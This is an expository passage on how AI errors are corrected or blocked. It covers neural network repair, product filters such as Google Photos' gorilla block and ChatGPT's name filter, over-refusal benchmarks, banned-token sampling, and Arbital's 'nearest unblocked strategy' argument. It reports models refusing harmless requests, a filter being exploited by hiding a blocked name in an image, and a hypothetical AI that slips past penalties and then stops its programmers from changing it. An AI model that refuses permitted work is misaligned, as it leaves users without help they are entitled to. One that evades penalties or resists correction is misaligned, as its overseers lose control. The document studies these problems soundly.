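The reject option leaves the answers it lets through unchanged, but it is not a targeted correction, because it withholds all doubtful answers, including many that would have been right. When *p* is 0.75, for example, three quarters of the withheld "spam" labels would have been correct. Chow's rule is optimal when the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. Exact probabilities are not strictly necessary, however. According to *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the classifier only has to determine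 on which side of each threshold the probability lies.

Confident errors are harder to catch with a reject option, which withholds answers below a confidence threshold. In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) show a photograph of a fox squirrel that the image recognition network SqueezeNet labelled as a sea lion with 99% confidence. A reject option would have let this answer through unless its threshold was above 99%.

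### Repairs with a proof

Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to change a network's weights that guarantees the right output for a list of inputs. Their method is easiest to follow in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. As long as the same units stay on, the output is a linear function of the input, so the inputs fall into regions with a different linear function in each. Changing a weight can change both the function inside a region and the region's boundary, which makes the effect of a repair hard to calculate.

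To separate the two effects, Sotoudeh and Thakur make two copies of the network. The first keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The second computes the output, and the repair changes the weights of only one of its layers. For any input, the output then varies linearly with the changes to that layer, so each requirement becomes a linear inequality. Linear programming finds the smallest change to the layer that meets every requirement, or proves that no such change exists.

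One of their examples is a tiny network whose output is −*x* for inputs from 0 to 1 and −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. The repair has to bring the output for 0.5 between −1 and −0.8, and the output for 1.5 between −0.2 and 0. If $\Delta_1$, $\Delta_2$ and $\Delta_3$ are the changes to the three weights that matter, the requirements are:

$$-1\le -0.5-0.5\Delta_1\le -0.8$$

$$-0.2\le -1-1.5\Delta_1+1.5\Delta_2+\Delta_3\le 0$$

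The smallest total change is $\Delta_1=0.6$ and $\Delta_2\approx1.13$, with the third weight unchanged. The two outputs become −0.8 and −0.2, as required. But even this smallest change alters every other output for inputs above 0 and up to 2. For example, the output for 0.9 goes from −0.9 to −1.44. The output also now jumps from −1.6 to about −0.47 at *x* = 1, where it was originally continuous.

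The largest network Sotoudeh and Thakur tested was SqueezeNet, which has 727,626 weights, less than a thousandth as many as a language model with a billion. They tried to correct its answers for 752 photographs that image networks often get wrong, of which it had labelled 18.6% correctly. In seven of ten layers, their method found a repair that made the network label all 752 correctly. It proved that no such repair existed in two layers and ran out of time on the last. The best repair lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.3 percentage points, from 93.6%. Two fine-tuning runs also got all 752 right, but lowered accuracy by 13.4 and 15.4 points.

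Fine-tuning did better than provable repair on handwritten digits obscured by fog. With the better of two settings, it raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 60 points and lowered it on clear digits by 3.2. The provable repair that least reduced accuracy on clear digits lowered it by 2.4 points and raised accuracy on new foggy digits by 42.9. But fine-tuning with the other setting lowered accuracy on clear digits by 31.4 points. The provable repair also guaranteed the right answer at every density of fog for the digits it covered, which fine-tuning could not do with either setting.

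A third test used a network of 13,350 weights that produces collision-avoidance advice for pilots. The safety rule applied to a five-dimensional region of inputs, but the method could handle only two-dimensional slices of it. The repair corrected every point on ten slices and kept all 5,466 previously correct test points correct, while fine-tuning made 650 of them wrong. Of 5,466 known errors outside the repaired slices, 290 remained after the repair.

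This test also showed a difficulty with using the method for suppression. The safety rule allowed either of two answers, but a single linear program cannot express "either this or that", so Sotoudeh and Thakur had to choose one answer for each point in advance. A requirement to avoid one label has the same form when there are three or more possible labels. Unlike a censor, this method must therefore be given a specific acceptable answer.

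Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, gives a stronger guarantee about other inputs. It leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small "patch network" that takes effect in the linear region containing the bad input. In one example, a network with two inputs should give an output between 0 and 2, but gives 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). The patch network subtracts half the sum of the two inputs within that region, which lowers the output to 1.7. Its effect falls quickly to zero outside the region.

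For any single bad input to a ReLU network, Fu and Li prove that their method can find a repair that fixes the whole region containing that input. Regions that do not touch it stay exactly the same, and neighbouring regions that already met the requirement continue to meet it. Despite its name, the repair is closer to an exception handler than to a patch. However, the network's arithmetic determines the region's borders, which need not match what people would count as the same case. A slightly different photograph of the same squirrel may fall in another region and stay wrong. The proof also does not apply to transformers, because the softmax function in attention is not piecewise linear.

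More recent work has extended provable repair to broader faults. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) correct discrimination between individuals. Their method uses calculated bounds on a network's outputs to guide the repair towards consistent results. On four standard data sets, the repair generalised to as much as 93.16% of all possible inputs. Such a repair changes the general mechanism, which is reasonable when the fault is also general.

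*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines how hard it is in principle to decide whether a network can be repaired by changing at most *k* weights, so that every input in one region gives an output in another. The problem is difficult because a program has to find a change and also check it against every input in the region. The paper conjectures that this is among the hardest problems of the form "there is a change that works for all inputs". It limits the number of changed weights so that the rest of the network's safety case, the argument that it is safe to use, still holds. Fu and Li's point about single weights casts doubt on this, since a repair can change very few weights and still affect outputs far from the fault.

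The table compares the four kinds of correction, with the two forms of verified repair on separate lines because they give different guarantees.

| Correction | What it changes | Guarantee for other inputs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The faulty code | Same result if they never use the changed code or its results | Can introduce new faults |
| Exception handler | What happens after a detected failure | Same result if no failure occurs | Misses wrong results that cause no error |
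| Filter | Whether a result gets through | Results that pass are unaltered | Blocks some good results and passes some bad ones |
| Verified repair by changing weights (Sotoudeh and Thakur) | One layer of weights | None beyond the listed points or regions | Can spoil results elsewhere |
| Verified repair by adding a network (Fu and Li) | The output in one linear region | Same result in regions that do not touch it | Similar cases in other regions can stay wrong |

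## Deciding which cases a block should cover

Any correction that leaves the general method unchanged needs a rule for when it applies. In the small matching program, the rule was a radius around one bad match. The makers of a real product have to decide which cases to block, then find a feature of those cases that a program can recognise.

### Scope and its two errors

If *S* is the scope of a correction (the cases that its makers want it to cover) and *B* is the set of cases that it actually blocks or changes, its two possible errors are

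$$\text{under-suppression}=S\setminus B,\qquad \text{over-suppression}=B\setminus S$$

where the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Engineers usually turn these into rates, namely the share of *S* that gets through and the share of cases outside *S* that the correction wrongly stops.

Suppose the scope is every reply that reveals the home phone number of Jane Roe, the private person in the earlier example. The table compares three simple blocks. One stops requests that match the original question word for word, another stops replies that contain the digits of the number, and the third stops any conversation that contains her name.

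| Request | In scope? | Block on the exact question | Block on the digits | Block on the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original question | yes | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| The same question in French | yes | missed | blocked | blocked |
| A request to spell out Jane Roe's number in words | yes | missed | missed | blocked |
| A request for the number at her address, without her name | yes | missed | blocked | missed |
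| A letter to another woman called Jane Roe | no | allowed | allowed | blocked (wrong) |
| An invoice number that contains the same digits | no | allowed | blocked (wrong) | allowed |

Although the block on the exact question stops no harmless requests, it misses three of the four bad cases. Using the blocks on the digits and the name together would catch all four, but it would also stop both harmless requests.

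Whether a block counts as one of these errors depends on the stated scope. If the company decided that its chatbot should never discuss anyone called Jane Roe, the letter would fall within the scope and blocking it would no longer count as an error, but the person trying to write it would be no better off. A company can always avoid recording any over-suppression by declaring a wide enough scope, so the scope itself needs to be justified.

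### A blocked label: Google Photos

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that labels users' pictures by subject, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label at all.

The block lasted for years. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test with 40,000 images in which searches for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" returned nothing. Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked, and the app could find a colobus monkey if the user left out the word "monkey". The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reports a test with 44 images in which searches for baboons and orangutans also failed. A Google spokesman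 said the company had prevented the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates.

There seems to be no later published test. The Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* states that the block was still in place nearly a decade after the error, but it doesn't describe a search that tested this. Google says in a post about the app's newer search feature that its Gemini models now handle complex queries, so the 2023 result may no longer hold.

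If Google's aim was to stop the app labelling people as gorillas, the block was too broad, because it also covered every photograph of a real gorilla. To remove the label only from pictures of people, a program has to recognise that a picture shows a person, and this was the judgement that had failed. A block could instead use a second label as a check. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports that Apple's software labelled a picture of dark-skinned cartoon characters as both "People" and "Animals". A rule against using both labels together would have caught that error, but it would also affect a picture of a child in front of a gorilla enclosure.

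Google chose a narrower correction after the organisation AlgorithmWatch showed in 2020 that Google's image-labelling service labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as "gun", and the same hand with a light overlay as "tool". According to Kayser-Bril, Google kept the "gun" label but now displays it only when the software's confidence is very high. Like a reject option, this preserves most correct uses of the label but does not block errors made with high confidence.

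The block on "gorilla" was also too narrow, because similar errors can appear under other words. Kayser-Bril found that Google's labelling service gave the label "Mammals" to dark-skinned cartoon characters but not to light-skinned ones. The New York Times reports that Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests. These are different products, and the errors may have different causes. But two former employees attributed the original error to a shortage of Black people in the training photographs, which blocking a word does not fix.

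### A blocked name: ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that OpenAI's ChatGPT ended any conversation that included certain names. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and traces the behaviour to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

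The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed misconduct at a company. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. OpenAI did not explain why it filtered the other names, but ChatGPT had also generated a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, a law professor.

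Hood needed a block on false statements about him. A simple program can't tell false statements about a person from true ones, but it can find a name, so OpenAI appears to have blocked his name instead. As a result, the filter also stopped true statements about Hood and any mention of other people with his name. The filter also covered the name David Mayer until OpenAI removed it and called its inclusion a mistake. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil with that name.

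Other people could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at the company Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in barely legible type inside a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. The owner of a website could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it. The filter did not apply to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies build products on its models. Even in ChatGPT, a false story that identified Hood only by his office would presumably have passed the filter.

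### Two blocked searches: AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries generated by a language model and shown above ordinary search results. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that the summaries gave misleading answers to the query "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and to the same question about "liver function tests". They listed many numbers without accounting for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so someone with serious liver disease might wrongly think their result was normal.

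Google withdrew the summaries for those two queries. When the technology site Gizmodo checked soon afterwards, both searches showed short excerpts from ordinary results instead (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). But rewordings such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test) still produced a summary at first, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).

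This correction over-suppressed almost nothing, because it covered only two strings of words, but it under-suppressed a great deal if the intended scope was misleading advice about liver tests. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, quoted by the diabetes charity DRWF, welcomed the removal but warned that the same question in other words might still bring up a misleading summary. She also objected to "nit-picking a single search result" when the wider problem was AI summaries about health.

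Google did not accept that wider description. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate, so the dispute was partly about which answers were bad. Still, Google could have withdrawn summaries for every question about the normal range of a medical test while it investigated. Mistakenly blocking a summary would have done fairly little harm, much less than when ChatGPT mistakenly ends a conversation, because users would still have had the search results.

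### What a request to forget covers

With the liver tests, people could at least agree that a reworded question was the same question, but sometimes even this is unclear. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) discuss three requests for which it is unclear in *Position*.

Suppose engineers try to make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The model no longer outputs that statement, but it still outputs that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. Since the tower stands in only one city, a reader can infer that Paris is the capital. To prevent this, engineers must suppress at least one of the two statements, and logic alone does not determine which. Suppressing the one about the capital seems less damaging, but the same problem arises with the Louvre, the French parliament and every other place described as being in the capital. Suppressing every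 statement that helps reveal the fact could remove much of what the model can say about France.

A request to forget the novelist Stephen King is unclear in scope for a different reason. It might cover facts about his life, his books, quotations from them, or discussions of work based on them. Someone worried about privacy would want to block the facts about his life, while a publisher worried about copyright would want to block the quotations. Neither would have much reason to stop a model from discussing the acting in a film of one of his novels.

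The last request is to stop a model helping people make bombs. The block could cover only step-by-step instructions, or also the chemistry behind them. A determined user could get around the narrow version by asking a series of ordinary chemistry questions and combining the answers. The wide version would affect students, teachers and chemists, few of whom have any interest in bombs.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that these boundaries are policy choices, which the training data cannot determine. Even when a method uses an explicit map of related facts, someone must decide how far to follow the links. A request to delete particular training documents is different because the documents specify what to remove.

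This conclusion is right, but some boundaries are still better than others. The purpose of a block narrows the choice considerably. If the purpose is to prevent bombings, the makers can ask how much closer an answer brings someone to a working bomb, and how many other people need the same answer. A general account of why some compounds are unstable helps students a lot and a bomb-maker only a little. A list of quantities and assembly steps does the reverse. The Paris example seems so hard partly because nobody has a reason to hide the capital of France, so there is no purpose to guide the choice.

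### How often models refuse harmless requests

When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, nobody writes down the exact scope of the refusals, so researchers have to infer it by testing the model. Refusing harmless requests is usually called *over-refusal*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program but shares words with requests about killing animals.

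Röttger and colleagues created XSTest, the first benchmark (standard test) for this problem. It contains 250 safe prompts in ten categories, handwritten to resemble unsafe ones, and unsafe prompts with matching structure for contrast. A model that refuses the unsafe prompts and answers the safe ones must be responding to more than alarming words. Cui and colleagues later used the same idea to build OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. Researchers now often use selections from both. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, uses 962 prompts from OR-Bench and 214 from XSTest. Another language model classifies each reply as a direct answer, direct refusal or indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies that are refusals of either kind.

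A low over-refusal rate is easy to achieve by refusing nothing, so it needs a second measure beside it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 models with downloadable weights and calculated two rates for each:

$$\text{over-refusal}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{harmless prompt})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance}=P(\text{unsafe reply}\mid\text{harmful prompt})$$

Their results on OR-Bench include these five models.

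| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata did badly on both, so refusing many harmless requests is neither necessary nor sufficient for stopping harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas infer that a model's refusal rate provides almost no information about how it handles harmful requests, but 21 models are too few to support that conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.46 to 0.41. Harmful replies are also harder to count than over-refusals, because two language models acting as judges agreed closely about over-refusal but differed substantially about which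 replies were harmful.

In an earlier comparison of 32 models, Cui and colleagues found that models with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests. Both results can be true. A model can answer a harmful prompt safely, for example by arguing against its premise, so it can have a low rate of harmful compliance without refusing often. Also, a comparison between different companies' models does not show what happens when one company makes its own model stricter. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, such a change can raise refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

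Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, provide evidence on both points from more recent models. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design and related tasks, with each set describing the same task for different proteins. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the "dual-use" version uses a toxin or a protein from a germ under the strictest controls. In May 2026, they gave each prompt to each of 19 models five times. The last column of the table shows the dual-use refusal rate minus the benign refusal rate, which is called Youden's *J* when written as a fraction.

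| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 are at opposite ends in how often they refuse, but their refusals carry almost equally little information about risk. Claude Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt in the test, so tightening the block in version 4.7 could not improve that result. Of the 23 prompts that only 4.7 refused, 21 were benign. The tighter block may have helped against disguised requests, which the test did not include.

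Refusals also show roughly which requests a company has chosen to block. On benign prompts, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme. On borderline prompts, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts but every request of any other type. The block therefore seems to depend on the type of task as well as the danger of the protein. Some refusals may come from filters outside the model, because Weidener and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a provider's filter withheld it.

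Scores like these depend on what the test-makers think a block should cover. Subtracting one refusal rate from the other counts every dual-use refusal as a success, but those prompts describe legitimate research, and a laboratory working on an antidote to a toxin would count the same refusals as failures. Weidener and colleagues wrote a separate set of 15 requests with an explicitly harmful aim, which any model should refuse. Grok 4.20 and all four Claude models refused these every time, while DeepSeek V3.2 refused once in 75 attempts.

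### Why most blocks can be mistaken

Over-refusal benchmarks use harmless prompts that look risky, so most users see mistaken refusals much less often than the scores suggest. If one harmless request in a thousand looked as risky as those in OR-Bench, and Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of them, as it does on the benchmark, it would mistakenly refuse about 111 of every million harmless requests. But harmful requests may also be rare, and then even a very accurate block will stop more harmless requests than harmful ones.

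Take a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A filter detects 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly stops only 0.1% of the harmless ones. It makes 95 correct blocks and lets 5 harmful requests through. It also stops 0.1% of 999,900 harmless requests, or about 1,000. Of roughly 1,095 blocks in total, about 91% are mistaken. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that the filter stops), the chance that a blocked request was really harmful is

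$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

The same filter performs very differently when harmful requests are more common.

| Harmful requests per million | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 999 | 51% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 990 | 9% |

Raising the detection rate would hardly help in the first row, because a filter that caught all 100 harmful requests would still wrongly block about 1,000 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to about 0.0095%, or one harmless request in 10,500, for half of the blocks to be correct at the original detection rate.

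Engineers can also apply the filter only where harmful requests are concentrated. If a quick first check could narrow the million requests to 10,000 without losing any of the 100 harmful ones, the filter would make 95 correct blocks and only about 10 mistaken ones. This assumes that the filter is as accurate on suspicious requests as on ordinary ones, which is optimistic because the harmless requests left after the first check are likely to be those that most resemble harmful ones.

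The risk of a mistaken block grows when a program sends many requests to complete one task. Weidener and colleagues point out that in automated protein design, a refusal at any step ends the process. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per step and independent errors, a harmless task of 100 steps has about a 9.5% chance of being blocked.

### When the price is worth paying

A block can be worthwhile even if nine in ten of its interventions are mistaken. Let *H* be the average harm that a correct block prevents, and *C* the average cost of a mistaken one. In the example, the filter does more good than harm if

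$$95H>1{,}000C,\qquad\text{or roughly}\qquad H>10.5C$$

The filter easily passes this test if it blocks requests for help with a weapon that could kill many people, and a mistaken block means a student has to consult a textbook. It fails if the harm is a rude joke and the mistaken blocks leave people without urgent medical information. *H* should count only the harm that the block prevents, which may be little if the user can reword the request or find the answer elsewhere. *C* depends heavily on what the user gets in place of the blocked answer.

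Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Google Photos team after the 2015 error, defended the block. She told The New York Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, while the wrong label perpetuates a harmful stereotype, and that with billions of users even a very rare error will reach somebody. This is a strong argument for the original block, because most users lose almost nothing if they can't search for gorillas, whereas the error severely insulted people who had done nothing to invite it.

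The comparison of *H* with *C* adds up effects across everyone, but mistaken blocks rarely affect everyone equally. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be a minor nuisance if each user met one mistaken block in a thousand requests. The name filter instead affected someone called Brian Hood whenever his name came up, and almost nobody else. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos. In one case, the related model Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who was proud to be Jewish because a reply might be discriminatory. Developers presumably intended such refusals to protect these groups, but they made the models less useful for talking about them. An average rate hides these differences, so testers need to report over-suppression separately for the groups and subjects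 it is most likely to affect.

Companies also have reasons to block more than the public would want. A racist label or a false accusation brings bad publicity and possibly a lawsuit, while a user who cannot find a picture of a chimpanzee usually gives up. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who spoke to The New York Times, suspected that by 2023 Google and Apple could tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations on it. In the newspaper's test, Google Lens, which searches the web with a picture, did not name a gorilla but returned photographs of other gorillas.

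A wide block is easiest to justify just after an error, when nobody yet knows how to build a narrower one. Mitchell supported removing the gorilla label "at least for a while". OpenAI dropped "David Mayer" from its filter within about a week of the first public questions about the name, while Google's block was still in place after eight years.

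## What a system produces when its first choice is blocked

Minsky assumed that a system still has other options after a censor blocks a bad result. A language model is convenient for testing this assumption because it assigns a probability to every possible next token, so we can see which token ranks second.

### Forbidding one word

Suppose a model gives four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the program forbids the first. The other three add up to only 0.5, so the program divides each of them by 0.5 to make the total one again. They become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Engineers call this step renormalisation. If the forbidden word had probability $p_b$, the new probability of any other word *i* is

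$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{1-p_b}$$

Suppose a language model gives its three most likely next words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15. Blocking the first word and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 raises the second to 0.6 and the third to 0.3. The second word is still twice as likely as the third, because the block carries no information about which alternative is better. If the second word is as harmful as the first and the others are harmless, the chance of a harmful word falls only from 0.8 to 0.6.

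To suppress a token, programs often add a negative number, called a logit bias, to its score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Latitude's *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias* shows the effect on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 41% and "par", the start of a lower-case "paris", 13%. A bias of −1 reduced "Paris" to 20%, just ahead of "par" at 18%. With a bias of −10, the model gave the same answer in lower case, "paris". When Latitude penalised "par" as well, the best remaining candidates were tokens that had started with only about 2% each, and the model wrote "France is a country", which does not answer the question.

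Near-copies come up so often because of how a model scores tokens. It multiplies its last vector *h* by a vector $w_i$ for each token, so the scores of two tokens differ by

$$s_i-s_j=h\cdot(w_i-w_j)$$

Tokens with similar vectors get similar scores in any context, and words with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so a model may replace a blocked word with one close in meaning. In an example from OpenAI, a recipe generator may write "saucepan" when a developer forbids "pot". The replacement may also be unrelated in meaning but follow the same words in another familiar phrase. In another of OpenAI's examples, a model that cannot follow "Once upon a" with "time" continues with "midnight dreary", from the opening line of a poem by Edgar Allan Poe.

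Replacing a blocked word with a synonym helps only if the developer objected to the word rather than its meaning. With other kinds of output, even a replacement that means something different can do harm. For example, if a program blocks the first digit of Jane Roe's telephone number, the model may write another digit and complete a number that belongs to someone else.

### Whether the replacement is better

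In *Negative Lexical Constraints in Neural Machine Translation* (2023), Jon, Variš and colleagues measured how penalising certain words affects translation quality. They translated 50 English sentences into Czech, chose words from each translation to penalise, and translated the sentences again. In one task, they penalised nearly all the main words, good or bad, to force a paraphrase, such as "He avoided the ball" for "He dodged the ball". In the other, they penalised only words that did not appear in a human translation, which were more likely to be mistakes. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

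| Penalty | All main words penalised | Only suspect words penalised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 49.4 |

The same method made translations worse in the first task and better in the second. The second result makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because human translations supplied both the list of suspect words and the standard for the score. On a second measure of quality, those translations were also slightly worse with the stronger penalty than with none. Still, the results suggest that the next choice is more likely to be an improvement when the blocked choice really was a mistake. Many of the bans also failed because the models produced a different form of the same word, which is easy in Czech because its words have many endings.

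### Blocking too late in a sentence

A program that forbids one token at a time can also force a model into a poor ending. Suppose a user asks who lives at a certain address. The model begins its reply with "Jane" 60% of the time and "I don't know" 40% of the time. After "Jane", it continues with "Roe" 98% of the time and "Smith" 2% of the time. If the program forbids "Roe", every reply that begins with "Jane" becomes "Jane Smith", so 60% of replies give a false name.

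The program would do much better to renormalise over whole replies. "Jane Smith" originally had a probability of 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.012. Removing "Jane Roe" raises this to 0.012/0.412, so about 3% of users read "Jane Smith" and the other 97% read "I don't know".

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) describes a sampler that waits until the model has written a complete banned phrase, then returns to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and chooses again. The paper compares this backtracking with banning individual tokens, using lists of up to 8,000 clichés. Banning tokens blocked many unrelated words, since a ban on "catatonic" can forbid every word that begins with the token "cat". With the longest list, it lowered the writing quality of the model Gemma 3 12B from about 68 to 28 out of 100, as judged by another language model. Backtracking removed every banned phrase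 and slightly raised the score, but it reduced generation speed by 69% with 1,000 phrases and by 96% with 8,000.

Sometimes a blocked word has no good alternative. In an example from Paech and colleagues, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list of banned words. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "Mural", 0.0005. A mild ban divides the probability of "Tapestry" by 100, to 0.0099. The sampler considers only words at least a tenth as likely as the top candidate, and "Mural" is still only about a twentieth as likely as "Tapestry", so the sampler picks "Tapestry" anyway.

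This "soft ban" is sensible for clichés because it allows them when the replacement would be nonsense. It would protect Jane Roe's number poorly, because it is most likely to allow the forbidden output when the model assigns it the highest probability. A program that blocks something harmful needs another way to handle cases where no alternative fits.

### Messages, refusals, partial answers and silence

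The table compares the main things a program can produce after a block.

| Result | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next best output | May fully answer the request | May have the same fault |
| Fixed message | Cannot contain new harmful material | Gives no help and reveals that a block exists |
| Refusal written by the model | Can explain itself and suggest another source | May repeat the forbidden material or give a false reason |
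| Safe partial answer | Keeps the harmless part of the help | May let the user work out the rest |
| Silence | Reveals least about the block | Looks like a fault, or like a true absence of results |

When a search for "gorilla" in Google Photos returned nothing, users might have concluded that they had no such pictures. The withdrawn summaries about liver tests had a better fallback because ordinary search results were already on the page. For a question about mixing two medicines, a partial answer could omit doubtful details and include advice to call a pharmacist immediately.

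The choice between a new answer and a fixed message depends on how often the new answer would also be bad. Let *q* be that probability, *v* the benefit of a good answer and *h* the harm of a bad one. If the fixed message does neither good nor harm, a new answer is the better choice when

$$(1-q)v>qh,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q<\frac{v}{v+h}$$

If a bad answer does 99 times as much harm as a good one does good, the error rate *q* must be below 1% for answering to do more good than harm on average. This rate should be measured on requests that have already produced one bad answer, where it is probably much higher than on ordinary requests.

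### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, makes a stronger argument against relying on the next option. It concerns a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on some goal. If *U* is the score and the programmers add a penalty large enough to rule out a set of actions *B*, the system changes from

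$$X=\arg\max_x U(x)\qquad\text{to}\qquad X'=\arg\max_{x\notin B}U(x)$$

where arg max means the action with the highest score. The score has not changed, so whatever made *X* attractive still counts in favour of similar actions. *X'* may therefore be almost the same as *X*, with just enough difference to escape the penalty.

Arbital's example is a system with the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with chores. As it becomes more capable, it finds that it could give people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for that. The system then turns to cocaine. After another penalty, it turns to inventing a drug that is on no list. Further penalties lead it to plan a machine that gives people heroin, then to pay humans to do it, then to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. After the last penalty, it goes back to chores and seems safe. By the time it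 finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates, it is capable enough to stop the programmers from changing it.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must search for actions, so that blocking one leads it to others that serve the same goal. There must be too many possible actions for anyone to check them all. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it. Finally, the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they want. A chess program doesn't need endless patches because the rules define a win. Arbital concludes that designers should list the kinds of action a system may take, instead of permitting everything except a list of forbidden ones.

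One commenter on the article objected that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise a crude goal with improvised penalties, so the problem has little bearing on workable designs. The article's author replied that advanced systems would probably end up maximising something over a wide range of actions anyway. The objection is fair for the happiness machine, but developers do train current models to score highly on imperfect measures of success and add penalties when the results are bad.

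### Blocks in games

Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, produced this pattern on purpose. They wanted to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalkeeper of NHL 26, an ice hockey game made by their employer, Electronic Arts. They trained a program with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and adjusts its weights to earn more reward, and they rewarded it mainly for scoring goals. In twenty separate runs, the program found only two strategies, one from each side of the goal.

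Fuchs and colleagues then kept a list of the strategies already found and withheld the reward for any goal that used the same type of shot within 2 metres of a listed one. They trained a new player each time they added a strategy. In each of two experiments, the first ten players found the two original strategies and eight more. Some of the new strategies used a different type of shot from almost the same position as an earlier one, and others scored without shooting. When the team first ran the method, six of the strategies matched weaknesses that human testers had found. The game's developers could remove these weaknesses by improving the goalkeeper, whereas forbidding more shots would only have led to the next weakness.

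A block learned from examples may miss more cases. *Trial without Error* (2017) discusses the video game Road Runner, in which a trained player can earn more points by dying at a precise moment and repeating the first level. The researchers wanted a neural network to block every action that led to such a death. They pointed out that a player acting at random might find deaths unlike those in the blocker's training examples and relearn the trick.

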